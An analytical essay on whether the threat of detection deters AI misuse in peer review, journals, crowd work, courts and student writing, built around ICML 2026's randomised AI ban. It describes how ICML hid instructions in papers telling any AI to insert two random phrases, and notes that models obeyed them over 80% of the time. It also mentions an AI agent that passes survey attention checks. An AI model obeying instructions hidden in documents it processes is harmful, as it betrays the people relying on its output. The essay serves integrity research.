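Each ICML paper contained a hidden instruction for any AI to include two phrases in its review. The organisers drew the phrases at random for each paper from a dictionary of 170,000, so the chance of drawing any given pair was below one in ten billion. Software searched each review for that paper's pair, and a person checked every match in case the reviewer had only noticed the instruction and mentioned it.

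Requiring two random phrases makes false accusations extremely rare. The organisers put the chance of even one false flag among the roughly 53,000 reviews under the ban at 1 in 10,000, or about 1 in 500 million per review. In the basic calculation, p0 was practically zero, so false accusations did not weaken the deterrent as they can with a classifier.

The trap misses most kinds of AI use. For example, a reviewer who asks a chatbot to polish a finished review, without giving it the paper, never triggers it. In tests shortly before the submission deadline, most models followed the hidden instruction more than 80% of the time. But Agarwal and colleagues concede that the trap was easy to circumvent, particularly once people knew about it, and it was public knowledge for almost the entire review period. Anyone who copied a paper's full text into an editor could read the instruction.

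On 18 March 2026 the organisers announced that they had flagged 795 reviews by 506 reviewers under the ban. They deleted those reviews and expelled 51 people who had more than half of their reviews flagged. Of the 506 reviewers, 398 were the nominated reviewers for papers still under consideration, and ICML rejected all 497 of those papers. The other 108 reviewers had no papers rejected as a result.

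The penalty also affected co-authors, who may have reviewed nothing. But it was milder than it sounds, because ICML accepted only 26.6% of submissions. If the 497 papers were of average quality, about 365 of them would have been rejected anyway, and authors can submit a rejected paper elsewhere.

### What reviewers did under the ban

All three available measures of AI use were lower under the ban, but by very different amounts.

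| Measure | Ban | Limited use | Relative difference | Randomised? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews that Pangram did not rate as human-written | 51.8% | 64.6% | 20% lower | Yes |
| Reviewers who reported using AI | 22.5% | 91.5% | 75% lower | No |
| Reviews the trap flagged | 1.5% | 2.9% | About 50% lower | No |

The Pangram result is the most reliable. Kim and colleagues used Pangram to classify 500 reviews from each randomised group, drawn from 940 papers that both groups had reviewed. It rated 48.2% of the reviews as human-written under the ban and 35.4% under limited use. The gap is 12.8 percentage points, give or take about six, so the ban reduced the number of AI-marked reviews by between a tenth and three tenths. ICML did not use Pangram to enforce the ban, so reviewers had no specific reason to try to fool it, although some may have expected ICML to use a classifier.

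Without the lottery, the ban would have looked much more effective. Pangram rated 59.0% of reviews as human-written among reviewers who asked for the ban and got it, compared with 29.0% among those who asked for limited use and got it. This 30-point gap is more than twice the gap under random assignment, and much of it presumably reflects differences between the reviewers who chose each policy.

In a second lottery, the organisers took a random tenth of the papers whose authors had allowed limited AI use and switched them to the ban. These papers went only to reviewers under the ban, many of whom had asked for it. Pangram rated 58.8% of the reviews of the switched papers as human-written, compared with 37.0% for the papers left alone, so the share marked as AI was about a third lower. The samples were smaller, but the result suggests that a conference can protect authors better by finding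 reviewers who want a ban than by imposing one on reviewers who don't mind either way.

Even under the ban, about half the reviews showed signs of AI, though the organisers had expected non-compliance to be "non-negligible, but not rampant". Evidence on the classifier's reliability comes from another machine learning conference, ICLR, which in 2026 required reviewers to disclose AI use but did not ban it. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026) collected 58 cases in which authors there alleged that a particular review was AI-generated. Pangram rated 50 of those reviews as fully AI-generated and two as fully human. In those 50 cases, the accusers often had concrete evidence, such as citations to nonexistent papers. The agreement would be weaker evidence if some of them had run Pangram before complaining, and accusations that single out blatant cases cannot show how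 Pangram treats a lightly edited review.

In the anonymous survey, a much lower share of reviewers under the ban, 22.5%, admitted using AI. Only 1,311 reviewers answered, about 7% of the total. Top-rated reviewers were over-represented, but correcting for this raises the admitted rate only to 23.3%. A larger problem is that 154 respondents did not say which policy they had been under, mostly because they were unsure. The survey's totals imply that about 108 of them, or 70%, had used AI. Some had probably forgotten their policy by July, and Kim and colleagues suspect that others were reluctant to name it. If all 108 had been under the ban, the admitted rate would rise to about 33%.

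That is still below Pangram's 52%, although one figure counts reviewers and the other counts reviews. Under limited use, the self-reported figure is higher, with 91.5% of reviewers reporting AI use and Pangram marking 64.6% of reviews. A classifier can't detect AI use by someone who asks a chatbot to explain a theorem and then writes the review herself. The fall of 20% may therefore understate how much the ban reduced AI use of every kind. The fall of 75% almost certainly overstates it, because it depends on reviewers admitting to AI use, and most of them chose their own policy.

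The trap comparison looks like the best test of enforcement, because pasting in a chatbot's verdict on a paper broke both policies but ICML acted on the trap only under the ban. The trap caught about half as many reviews under the ban as under the limited-use policy. However, the comparison covers all reviewers, including the many who had asked for the limited-use policy because they wanted to use AI. Restricting it to the randomised reviewers would fix this, but those under the ban would still have had more reason to look for the trap's phrases and delete them.

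The length of the reviews is better evidence that behaviour really changed. Papers that the organisers switched to the ban received reviews averaging 3,383 characters, about 7% shorter than the 3,633 for papers left alone. Shortening a review is not an obvious way to fool a detector, so concealment alone probably doesn't explain the difference. Scores, reviewers' confidence and acceptance rates hardly differed. The area chairs, who oversee reviewers, rated the longer reviews very slightly higher, but this difference did not appear when Kim and colleagues compared the randomised reviewers with each other.

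### How many rule-breakers the trap caught

ICML had 17,886 reviewers, and about 63% of them, or 11,268, were under the ban. The trap flagged 506, which leaves 10,762. The survey excluded people whom ICML had caught, so its admitted rate of 22.5% applies to the remainder and implies about 2,421 undetected rule-breakers. The share caught was then

506 / (506 + 2,421) ≈ 0.17

or roughly one in six. This assumes that the reviewers who answered the survey resemble those who did not, and that they told the truth. Both assumptions probably flatter the trap. With an admitted rate of 33%, the share falls to about one in eight. Counting reviews gives a lower figure still. If half of the 53,000 reviews under the ban involved AI, the trap caught 795 out of 26,500, or 3%, though some of those reviews may have involved nothing worse than a permitted grammar checker.

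The risk of being caught averaged one in six, but it varied widely with how reviewers used AI. A reviewer who uploaded the paper and pasted back the answer unread had perhaps an 80% chance of leaving the phrases in. One who used a chatbot to reword a finished review ran almost no risk, and across both policies 73.8% of the reviewers who used AI said they had used it for editing or polishing. The trap was most likely to catch reviewers who had handed over the whole job, which is probably what a conference would want, but it left others an easy way to keep breaking the rule safely.

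The average material penalty was small. If the rejected papers were of average quality, ICML would otherwise have accepted about 132 of them, an average loss of 0.045 accepted papers for each of the roughly 2,900 rule-breakers. By comparison, 76.3% of the reviewers who used AI said it had saved them time. This estimate of the penalty excludes the embarrassment of telling co-authors why their paper was rejected, which may be the larger part of the penalty on Nagin's account of deterrence. Reviewers also could not know these odds when they decided whether to break the rule, and some may have thought the risk was much higher.

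### How much of the fall was deterrence

ICML compared a ban on AI with permission to use it, but did not test a ban that it had promised not to check. The trial therefore cannot show whether any compliance came from fear of detection or respect for the rule.

In the survey, 609 reviewers who had not used AI explained why. The most common reason, cited by 61.7%, was compliance with the policy. The rule therefore mattered to them, but they may have complied out of respect for it or fear of the penalty, and Kim and colleagues do not report fear separately. Many gave reasons that would have applied without any rule. About 22% wanted to preserve their own judgement, a similar share distrusted AI's ability to review, and 12% saw no need for it. The survey also took place more than three months after the rejections, and respondents' views of the policy may have changed since they wrote their reviews.

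The trial does put a rough limit on what the threat can have added. If fear explained the entire difference between the randomised groups, extending the prohibition from AI judgements to all AI use would have deterred about a fifth of AI-marked reviews, and at most about three tenths. Any contribution from respect for the rule, or from better concealment, lowers that figure. The limit does not cover AI use that leaves no mark on the text. It also excludes whatever the threat against delegating judgement prevented, because that threat applied to both groups.

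The randomised reviewers were also unusual in that they had all said they could work under either policy. Most of them presumably had little to gain from AI, so a small threat should have been enough to stop them, yet about half of their reviews under the ban still showed signs of AI use. ICML did not impose the ban on anyone who had strongly preferred limited use, so the trial does not show how such people would have reacted. They might have obeyed less because they valued AI more, or resented the rule and hidden their use better.

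In the survey, 36.5% of reviewers under the limited-use policy reported at least one use that it explicitly prohibited, compared with 22.5% of those under the ban. Under limited use, 24.2% had used AI to brainstorm feedback or questions, and 16.2% to draft an outline or part of the review. The difference between the groups is weak evidence that people obey a complete ban better than a partial one, because the limited-use group included most of the keenest AI users and a partial rule leaves more room for honest mistakes. Reviewers who admitted inappropriate or borderline use often blamed uncertainty about what was allowed, as well as overwork and time pressure.

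Many respondents wanted conferences to assign fewer papers per reviewer and match papers better to reviewers' expertise, which could address overwork without a detector. In situational prevention terms, this would reduce b, because a reviewer with two papers in her own field gains less from a chatbot than one with six papers outside it. ICML did not vary the workload, so we don't know whether this would work better than the trap.

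### After the rejections

The randomised reviewers wrote their reviews before ICML rejected anyone's paper for this offence, so the trial measures how people responded to a warning. Seeing colleagues lose papers might have a stronger effect, because the rejections showed that the organisers would carry out the threat, or a weaker one, because the announcement of the rejections explained exactly how the trap worked and how to avoid it.

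NeurIPS, which reviewed its papers a few months later, would be a natural place to look for evidence, but its organisers have published no count of the reviewers they caught breaking its rules on AI. The main track prohibited reviewers from uploading papers to chatbots of their own choosing, and the organisers hid instructions in the papers using a method that ICML had shared with them. In the evaluations and datasets track, NeurIPS banned reviewers from using AI at all and threatened to reject the papers of serious offenders. The organisers told The Transmitter that they could not discuss the hidden instructions in detail without making them less effective (*Scientists decry conference's use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews*, 2026).

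A count would be hard to compare with ICML's anyway. Sara Atito, an AI researcher at the University of Surrey, found the same instruction in all four papers she reviewed, whereas ICML drew new phrases for each paper. Reviewers can more easily warn each other about a repeated instruction. The Transmitter quotes phrases as ordinary as "The claims of the paper", which an honest reviewer might well write by chance.

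The traps at NeurIPS also misled at least one reviewer. Sören Auer, a computer scientist in Hannover, saw the hidden text when he converted a paper to a Word document. He initially rejected the paper because he thought its authors had planted the instruction to manipulate the review, but reversed his decision after finding another hidden instruction in a second paper. Auer suspects that other reviewers may have made the same mistake without correcting it. The organisers said they were telling reviewers who noticed the text not to penalise the paper.

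Auer also objects that a trap treats reviewers as suspects and erodes the trust that reviewing depends on. Nihar Shah, who led the effort at ICML, reports "overwhelming support" from researchers who were tired of pasted AI reviews. ICML's survey contains both views. Several respondents praised the trap but called it "already obsolete" because reviewers and newer models could get around it. Others argued that unenforceable rules punish honest reviewers without affecting bad actors. If the traps reduce goodwill, reviewers may refuse to review or do so carelessly, and a count of AI use would miss both effects.

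The NeurIPS position-paper track provides a hint about deterrence among authors, though not among reviewers. Pangram flagged many of its submissions as largely AI-written, even though ICML's rejections were widely known by then. ICML's punishment of reviewers evidently did not deter these authors much, but they had little reason to think that a trap for reviewers would catch them.

NeurIPS was also running a randomised experiment in which reviewers worked unaided, with open-ended AI help or with structured AI help. The experiment varies the help reviewers receive, not their risk of punishment, so it will not show whether detection deters misuse either. A conference could easily test this by telling a random half of its reviewers, before they start, that ICML rejected 497 papers, and then running the same classifier on both halves' reviews.

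## Bans on AI writing in journals, paid online work and courts

ICML's trial covered a single round of reviewing, so it could not show whether a ban's effect lasts. The ten journals of the American Association for Cancer Research (AACR) banned reviewers from using generative AI in late 2023. Two AACR staff members later ran a classifier over a longer period, covering four years of submissions.

### Reviewers at the cancer journals

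Evanko and Di Natale, in *Quantifying and Assessing the Use of Generative AI by Authors and Reviewers*, analysed 29,544 reviewer comments from 2021 to 2024. The classifier flagged only 4 of the 12,908 comments submitted before ChatGPT existed, so false positives hardly affect the results. Detections rose quickly from early 2023, fell in the last quarter of that year after the ban, then began to rise again. In 2024 the classifier flagged 348 of 7,211 comments, or 4.8%.

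The size of the fall is uncertain. Evanko and Di Natale describe it as more than 50%, but their counts fell from 46 to 34, or 26%. The share of comments flagged could have halved only if the number of comments had risen by about half in one quarter, but their totals suggest a steady 1,800 to 1,900 a quarter. One of the counts may be a misprint, or they may have compared the 34 with the number expected from the earlier upward trend. Taken alone, the counts are weak evidence of any effect, since a difference of 12 would arise by chance about one time in five. The earlier upward trend makes chance a less likely explanation.

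Any effect the ban had did not last. In 2024 the classifier flagged an average of 87 comments a quarter, nearly twice as many as just before the ban. AI use might have grown faster without the rule, but there is no comparable group of journals to test this against. The rate of flagged comments was low compared with ICML, where Kim and colleagues found that 22.5% of surveyed reviewers who were barred from using AI admitted using it, but a survey can also pick up uses that leave no trace in the text.

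Reviewers had little reason to expect detection. Briefly's *AI tool detects LLM-generated text in research papers and peer reviews*, a digest of a 2025 article in Nature, quotes the publisher as intending "to start screening all incoming manuscripts" and reviews, which implies that it had not done so before. The AACR record is therefore mainly evidence about a rule without routine checks. The announcement may plausibly have made some reviewers cautious for a few months, until they saw that nothing happened to those who ignored the rule.

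### Authors who must disclose

Most journals, including the AACR's, let authors use AI for writing as long as they disclose it. *AI Tool Detects LLM-Generated Text in Research Papers and Peer Reviews* (Price, 2025) relays the AACR's finding that fewer than 25% of authors disclosed their use. The Nature article itself reports that, for January to June 2025, Pangram flagged the abstracts of 36% of 7,177 manuscripts, while authors disclosed AI use in 9% of all submissions. Even if every manuscript with a disclosure was among those flagged, three in four flagged manuscripts had none.

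Published papers show a wider gap between AI use and disclosure. *Rising Prevalence of Detected AI-Generated Text in Medical Literature* (2026) examined 7,251 medical articles and found AI-generated text in 195, of which six (3.1%) disclosed it. Another nine articles disclosed AI use that the classifier did not flag. Some honest authors evidently use AI too lightly for a classifier to detect, so the number of undisclosed users is probably higher than the number flagged.

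*Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge* (He and Bu, 2025) is the largest comparison of journals with and without AI policies, covering 5,114 leading journals and 5.2 million papers published from January 2021 to June 2025. He and Bu estimated the prevalence of AI writing in each group of journals from the frequencies of adjectives, some of which chatbots use much more than people do. AI writing grew at about the same rate whether or not a journal had a policy, and three other detection methods gave similar trends.

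Most of the policies never tried to reduce AI writing, although the title suggests that they failed to do so. Of the 5,114 journals, 3,556 required disclosure and only 27 banned AI. Among those requiring disclosure, 96.8% allowed authors to use AI for writing and editing. An author who polishes a paper with a chatbot and discloses this complies with these policies but still adds to the AI writing that He and Bu measured. Their method cannot distinguish polished text from text that a chatbot wrote outright.

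He and Bu also did not know when each journal adopted its policy, so they could not compare the same journal before and after. Nearly 800 more journals began requiring disclosure between January and October 2025, and many papers in the study must have gone through review before their journal had any rule.

He and Bu's figures on disclosure are stronger evidence against the policies. They examined the full text of 75,172 papers published since 2023, and 76 disclosed AI help with the writing. The rate rose from 0.01% in early 2023 to 0.43% in early 2025. For early 2025, they estimated that about 40 papers showed signs of AI for every one that disclosed it. Two-thirds of the disclosing papers appeared in journals with AI policies, but about 70% of all the journals had policies, so authors may have been no more likely to disclose when a journal required it.

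Many authors may not know the rule or may think that polishing doesn't count. Others may keep quiet because they fear harsher scrutiny, as He and Bu suggest. The AACR data give them some reason to, since manuscripts with AI-generated text were substantially more likely to be rejected before review. That may be because weaker papers contain more AI text, but an author who sees only the higher rejection rate could still conclude that it is safer to say nothing, particularly where nobody checks.

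### Disclosure with a penalty at ICLR

The machine learning conference ICLR required authors and reviewers to disclose any use of a language model under its 2026 rules, and those who broke the rules could have their papers rejected. Emi (2025), in *Pangram Predicts 21% of ICLR Reviews are AI-Generated*, still reported that about a fifth of the reviews were entirely AI-written. Plagiarism Today's *AI Conference Overrun with AI Peer Review* (2025) adds that more than half showed some sign of AI, whereas nearly all the reviews from the 2022 conference were classified as fully human. These figures do not show how many reviewers broke the rules, because a reviewer could have used AI and complied by disclosing it, keeping the paper confidential and making no false claims.

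NeurIPS rejected position papers largely on a classifier's scores, but ICLR decided to act only on other evidence. It ran two classifiers on every review and told the area chairs which reviews both had rated as entirely AI-written. The area chairs treated the flag as one possible sign of a poor review. During the reviewing period, ICLR had warned that reviewers who posted very poor reviews could lose their own papers. In its retrospective, published in March 2026, it mentioned only that it would remove reviewers with repeated low-quality reviews from future reviewing. Removal may be a mild punishment, since reviewers had an average of five papers to review in two weeks, according to Slashdot's *Major AI Conference Flooded With Peer Reviews Written Fully By AI* (2025).

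ICLR was stricter with authors who cited publications that do not exist. Software compared each reference with bibliographic databases, and at least three people checked every flagged paper. ICLR rejected every paper confirmed to contain invented references, subject to appeal. It rejected 779 of 19,525 submissions (4%) without full review, but this total covers every kind of violation. Invented references also appear outside computer science. Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* reports that one publisher's rate was more than fourteen times that of the most selective journals.

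For 2027, ICLR reduced what reviewers gain from using AI, which is a form of situational prevention. Its *Policy on LLM use for writing reviews or meta reviews* requires anyone who uses AI on a review to also submit an assessment written without it, along with the whole exchange with the chatbot. A reviewer who obeys still has to do the work and saves little time. Someone willing to lie can have a chatbot write the "original" assessment too, but ICLR reserves the right to check for this with classifiers and to reject the reviewer's papers. Authors must now include a section on their AI use in every paper, so they can't hide it without making a false statement.

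### Paid online work

People who do small paid tasks online have less to lose by using AI than reviewers do, because they are usually anonymous to the researcher who hires them. They also earn more per hour if they answer faster. In *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work*, Veselovsky, Ribeiro and colleagues (2023) estimated that about 30% of such workers used AI to summarise texts when given no instruction about it. Asking workers not to use AI and making it harder to use, for example by disabling copy and paste, roughly halved that share.

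The request relied on people's willingness to follow a rule, and the technical obstacles made the rule harder to break, so neither measure depended on catching anyone. Together they reduced detected AI use by a larger proportion than ICML's ban did, although the tasks, people and detectors were all different. As at ICML, part of the fall may have been people hiding their AI use. The request also had a drawback, because workers who received it included fewer of the key facts in their summaries.

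By 2025 AI use had spread to surveys, where it can spoil the data unnoticed. In *Generative AI Meets Open-Ended Survey Responses* (2025), Zhang, Xu and Alvero found that 34% of participants from a popular recruitment platform reported using language models to help answer open-ended questions. In *The potential existential threat of large language models to online survey research* (2025), Westwood built an AI agent that completed surveys by itself and passed 99.8% of standard attention checks. Disabling copy and paste does little against software that can fill in the form itself. A survey company can refuse to pay for AI-generated answers only if it can identify them.

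### Invented citations in court

Courts seldom need to determine whether AI wrote a filing, because chatbots sometimes cite cases that do not exist, and a judge or opposing lawyer can expose this by looking the case up. A lawyer falsely accused of inventing a case can produce it. Sanctions publicly name the lawyer, so detection should deter misuse in court filings if it does so anywhere.

The first widely reported sanction was a $5,000 penalty that a New York court imposed in Mata v. Avianca in June 2023. The programmer Simon Willison hoped at the time that the publicity would "inoculate" lawyers. In *AI Hallucination Cases*, Willison (2025) called that hope naive. Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, keeps a database of decisions worldwide in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on invented material. It also includes some cases in which AI use was only alleged.

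| Date of count | Decisions listed | Average added per day since the previous count |
|---|---|---|
| Late May 2025 | 129 | |
| 29 December 2025 | 712 | 2.7 |
| Early May 2026 | 1,398 | 5.4 |
| 10 October 2026 | 2,184 | 5.0 |

The counts come from The Decoder's *Lawyers submitted AI-generated fake legal content*, Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025), the database itself and the legal data company Vaquill. The total is still rising, but the rate barely changed during 2026. If AI-assisted filings multiplied in that time, a smaller share of them may now end in a reprimand. The steady rate could also mean that judges have stopped writing about every instance, or that Charlotin has reached the limit of what he can find. Nobody knows how many filings involve AI, so we can't tell from the database which explanation is right.

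Some of the early offenders did not understand that AI tools can produce false results. In *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, Pfefferkorn found this in many of the 114 cases studied, which involved American lawyers and ran up to October 2025. A threat cannot deter people who do not realise that it applies to them. About 90% of the firms involved were solo practices or had at most 25 lawyers, and such firms may have nobody to spare for a second check.

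Lawyers' ignorance of the risks is now a weaker explanation for these filings. Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* describes a lawyer who chaired the AI subcommittee at a firm that had trained more than 200 employees. He filed quotations that did not exist, and the court ordered him to pay $2,500. Five lawyers in Pfefferkorn's sample appeared in more than one case, although some may have filed the second document before anyone challenged the first.

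Lawyers may still wrongly assume that AI products made for them are safe. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article that found error rates of 17% to 33% in legal research tools, though newer versions may do better. Vaquill found a named tool in 117 American cases involving lawyers, and roughly 30 to 40 of those cases involved a product sold to lawyers.

American cases involving lawyers rose from 4 in 2023 and 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025 and 361 in 2026 up to October. Growth in AI use must account for much of this increase, which is far too steep to blame on a change in lawyers' attitudes to risk. People who represent themselves are a rough comparison group, because they have no licence to lose and courts treat them more leniently. Among the decisions Charlotin lists from 23 April to 6 May 2026, seven of the 15 involving lawyers carried a monetary penalty, compared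 with none of the 25 involving self-represented litigants.

If sanctions strongly deterred lawyers, their share of the cases should have fallen. In October 2025, the American entries included 114 cases involving lawyers and 160 involving people representing themselves, so lawyers accounted for 42%. A year later, the counts were 587 and 885, and lawyers accounted for 40%. This is only weak evidence against a large deterrent effect, because lawyers may have taken up AI faster than people representing themselves, in which case a steady share could hide some deterrence.

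The penalties are mostly small. Vaquill found monetary penalties of more than one dollar in 158 of the 587 lawyer cases, with a median of $3,000, though some of these sums include the other side's legal fees. It found professional sanctions in 116 cases. The highest monetary penalty was $110,204. In New York, a judge ended a case over false citations and later ordered the lawyer to pay nearly $39,000, according to Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K*.

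The basic calculation helps explain why such exposure might deter so little. Few lawyers intend to cite an invented case, but they do choose whether to spend time checking. Suppose that checking a brief takes two hours, worth $600, that one unchecked brief in 20 contains an invented case, and that the court always notices and imposes a $3,000 fine. The expected fine for not checking is then $150, so a lawyer who thinks only of money will skip the check, even though the court catches every invented case. The total penalty, including lost clients and embarrassment, would have to be equivalent to more than $12,000 for checking to be worthwhile. As AI tools invent fewer cases, the incentive to check weakens further.

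Judges punish concealment more heavily. In Fletcher v. Experian, the appeals court ordered a lawyer to pay $2,500 and wrote that it would probably have imposed less if she had been more forthcoming. In the case that produced the $110,204 total, the court found that deleting the fake cases while keeping the legal claims they supported was a cover-up. The heavier penalties give lawyers a reason to confess once someone has noticed, but little additional reason to check their filings beforehand.

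Florida has taken a more direct approach by requiring filings to include a signed statement that the authorities cited exist and the citations are accurate. A lawyer who signs can no longer plead ignorance, and the requirement serves as a reminder while there is still time to check. Pfefferkorn expects some lawyers to sign and file invented cases anyway. The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court that decided Fletcher, considered its own certification rule but declined to adopt it.

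## Whether the threat of detection stops students

Years before ChatGPT appeared, many universities required students to submit essays through software that searches for copied passages. Supporters of AI detectors often cite that experience as evidence that the threat of detection deters cheating.

### Plagiarism software before ChatGPT

Students at a Croatian medical school copied much less when they were warned of both detection and a penalty. The school set the same essay task in three different years. It told one group of 111 students only to write an original essay based on one of four articles. It warned the next group, of 87, against plagiarism and explained what it was and how to avoid it. Copied text made up 17% of the essays in one of these groups and 21% in the other. The school told the third group, of 92, that software would examine their essays and that anyone who had plagiarised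 would face a penalty, and copied text made up 2% of their essays.

The threat had a much larger effect than the explanation, which apparently changed little. But the groups came from different years, and the third faced the software and the penalty together, so we can't tell which of the two mattered. The software counted only runs of six or more words that matched the source (Dee and Jacob, 2010, *Rational Ignorance in Education*), so some students may have kept copying but changed a word here and there.

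Other universities saw smaller effects or none. *Can Humans Detect AI?* (Tabach, 2026) cites a study by Batane at the University of Botswana, where plagiarism fell from 20.5% to 16.2% after students heard that Turnitin would check their work, with the largest drop in the worst cases. *Originality Detection Software In A Graduate Policy Course* (2011) found that plagiarism in a graduate social work course fell after Turnitin was introduced, but later rose part of the way back.

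Only one of these studies randomised the threat, and it found no effect. *Does the adoption of plagiarism-detection software in higher education reduce plagiarism?* (Youmans, 2011) describes two classes at California State University, Northridge, in which the professor told a random half of the students that software would scan their term papers. The software scanned every paper, and the warned students plagiarised as much as the rest. Two classes are a small sample, though. The warned students could also easily have told their classmates, and some of those classmates may have expected a scan anyway, either of which would hide a real effect.

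In a second study, Youmans had students write two papers. Those who knew more about the detection software plagiarised less in the first paper but not in the second. Students who copied tended to return to the same sources.

Turnitin's own figures look better. Plagiarism Today's *New Turnitin Study on the Impact of Plagiarism Detection in Higher Education* reports the company's earlier finding that papers with more than half their text unoriginal became 33.4% less common over five years in schools that used its product. But there is no sign of a comparison group, and the count came from the same software whose checks students were trying to pass. It would fall whether students stopped copying or learned to reword their sources. EdSurge's *Is Plagiarism Down?* (2015) reports that Susan Schorn, who coordinates writing courses at the University of Texas at Austin, found that Turnitin missed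 a great deal of plagiarism.

Dee and Jacob tested instruction instead of a threat. In autumn 2007 they recruited 28 courses at a selective American college and sorted them into pairs that often shared a teacher. Students in one randomly chosen course from each pair had to take an online tutorial before they could upload an essay. The tutorial showed correct and incorrect uses of a source side by side and ended with a nine-question quiz. None of the 573 students knew they were in a study.

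In the courses without the tutorial, 3.3% of papers contained plagiarism, almost all of it copied sentences and phrases. The tutorial reduced this by about two percentage points, or roughly two-thirds. Students with low scores on the SAT, the American admissions test, plagiarised most, and among them the reduction was about ten points. Dee and Jacob surveyed the students a month after term, and about half replied. Those who had taken the tutorial knew more about plagiarism, but the evidence that they thought detection or punishment more likely was much weaker. Better knowledge therefore probably explains most of the effect.

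This is hard to reconcile with the Croatian result, where explanation alone achieved little. The American students submitted their essays electronically, so they may already have expected a check. Dee and Jacob acknowledge that electronic submission could have deterred plagiarism in all 28 courses. Students may also learn more from a compulsory quiz than from a briefing. Online tutorials do not always work so well, as *Online Plagiarism Training Falls Short in Biology Classrooms* reports.

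Dee told Inside Higher Ed that the experiment had left him "somewhat agnostic" about detection software, because students who don't know how to avoid plagiarism may go on committing it. He expected teachers to have more success if they used the software's results to start a lesson on writing. In *Using a constructive feedback approach to effectively reduce student plagiarism*, White, Owens and Nguyen report that the psychology school at the University of Sydney turned to giving first-year students feedback because its own evidence suggested that software used purely as a deterrent was relatively ineffective.

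Teaching students the rules can probably prevent only some AI misuse. It may help those who don't know whether a course lets them polish their paragraphs with a chatbot, but students who submit a chatbot's essay as their own seldom do so because they don't know it is cheating.

### What a matched source proves

Unlike any AI classifier, plagiarism software shows the marker both the suspicious passage and the text it came from, so anyone can compare the two.

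Someone needs to check the software's scores by reading the papers, because the scores are often misleading. Dee and Jacob read the papers that Turnitin scored highest, with 15% or more of their text matching other sources, and found clear plagiarism in only about half. Most of the other matches were properly quoted passages or oddly formatted bibliographies. Among papers scoring between 8% and 10%, only 16% contained plagiarism. These errors need not have harmed anyone, since a reader could see the quotation or bibliography and dismiss the match.

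A chatbot composes new text, so a marker who sees that a classifier has given an essay a score of 95% usually has no original to compare it with. Delphino (2025), in *Assessing the Prevalence of AI-assisted Cheating in Programming Courses*, argues that a fair hearing needs evidence about as strong as two matching texts, and therefore doubts that any detection scheme will deter students from cheating with AI. Many universities have accepted the point about evidence. Lucky Atamhenwan, who tested Turnitin's AI detector, told Times Higher Education that most institutional guidelines say a detector's score does not prove misconduct by itself.

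A plagiarism score that is right half the time can support a sounder case than an AI score that is right nine times in ten, because the university can check the source. In the basic calculation, this check lowers p0 by removing most false accusations and raises p1 by making a charge hard to deny. With an AI score, the university can lower p0 only by accepting a lower p1.

Students who fear a plagiarism check can avoid trouble by quoting properly or not copying. But Tabach points out that people who fear an AI detector often have no idea what "AI-sounding" text looks like, and that even honest writers may change their style for fear of a false accusation.

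Some evidence of AI use comes close to the matched source that plagiarism software provides, such as an invented reference, a saved chatbot conversation or a document's version history. A classifier score is not evidence of this kind, so the record of plagiarism software is a better guide to whether such evidence might deter students than to whether a classifier might.

### An experiment with warned writers

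No published field experiment seems to have randomly varied whether a university's students expected an AI detector, and no study seems to have compared a university before and after it switched one on or off. Universities that have dropped their detectors have no record of flags after the software was removed. To compare AI use before and after, they would need to keep running a classifier privately or measure AI use in some other way. *Guidance Over Adoption* (2026) describes a randomised trial in seven sections of an econometrics course in Chile, but the trial concerned the use of a course chatbot for study, not detection.

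Such an experiment would have to be large. Suppose 30% of students misuse AI and the threat of detection cuts this to 25%. To have an 80% chance of noticing the difference, researchers would need about 1,250 students in each group, even with a perfect measure of misuse. They would need more if they assigned whole courses to each group instead of individual students, as Dee and Jacob did, to stop the warning from spreading between classmates.

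Tabach's experiment had 21 writers, mostly friends and classmates with some graduate education. Each wrote one short piece in favour of remote work and one against it, with a chatbot available beside the text box. Twelve saw a notice that an AI detection tool would analyse their submission and that the researcher would record the score. The other nine saw no notice. People alternated between the groups in order of arrival, although Tabach calls the assignment random in the paper's abstract. The groups were uneven because some people dropped out.

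Tabach measured copying by comparing each submission with every reply the writer had received from the chatbot. A score of 1 meant the writer had pasted in a reply word for word, and a score near 0 meant the submission kept almost none of the chatbot's wording. The median was 0.953 for the warned writers and 0.978 for the others, so the typical writer in both groups copied nearly everything. Sentence length, vocabulary and use of contractions also overlapped heavily between the groups.

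The median could miss some deterrence, however, because it barely shifts if a threat makes a few people give up AI and doesn't affect the rest. Three writers did not use the chatbot at all on at least one task, and Tabach reports that nobody in the unwarned group abandoned it. But if three of the 21 writers would have worked unaided anyway, there was about a one-in-six chance that all three would land among the 12 who were warned.

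The warned writers also took longer, with a median of about 11 minutes per piece compared with 9, and exchanged slightly more messages with the chatbot. They may have been trying to make its text sound more human. Criminologists would call this restrictive deterrence, since the writers kept using AI but did so more carefully. With so few people, a few slow writers could just as easily explain the extra time.

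Tabach then asked 251 people to compare pairs of texts, one by a warned writer and one by an unwarned writer, and pick the one "written by a human". They chose the warned writer's text in 54.1% of 1,999 comparisons. A gap this large would arise by chance about once in 4,000 experiments if the comparisons were independent, but they were not, because the judges rated the same 41 texts repeatedly. A single writer with a distinctive style could have influenced hundreds of comparisons.

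One writer had a large effect on the result. This participant, who was warned and never sent the chatbot a message, wrote two texts that judges picked 72% and 76% of the time. Without them, the overall figure falls to 52.1%, which chance could produce about one time in 14 even if the comparisons were independent. As Tabach says, most of the other warned texts still scored above 50%. Whether this writer should be excluded depends on why they avoided the chatbot. If they did so because of the warning, they would be the clearest case of deterrence in the study.

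Even a large version of this experiment would provide little evidence about misuse, because the instructions invited the writers to use the chatbot and they faced no penalty for a high detection score. The result weakly suggests that mentioning a detector, with no rule or penalty behind it, does not stop most people from pasting in AI text.

### What students say would stop them

Researchers can use surveys to study penalties they could not impose in an experiment. Playfoot, Quigley and Thomas (2024) surveyed 160 psychology undergraduates in the UK in March 2023 for *Hey ChatGPT, give me a title for a paper about degree apathy*. About 32% said they would use AI to help write an assignment, and 15% said they already had. The students then rated how likely they would be to use it, from 1 ("Not at all") to 5 ("Extremely"), at seven levels of risk of being caught, from 0% to 99%. They did the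 same for seven punishments, from none to expulsion.

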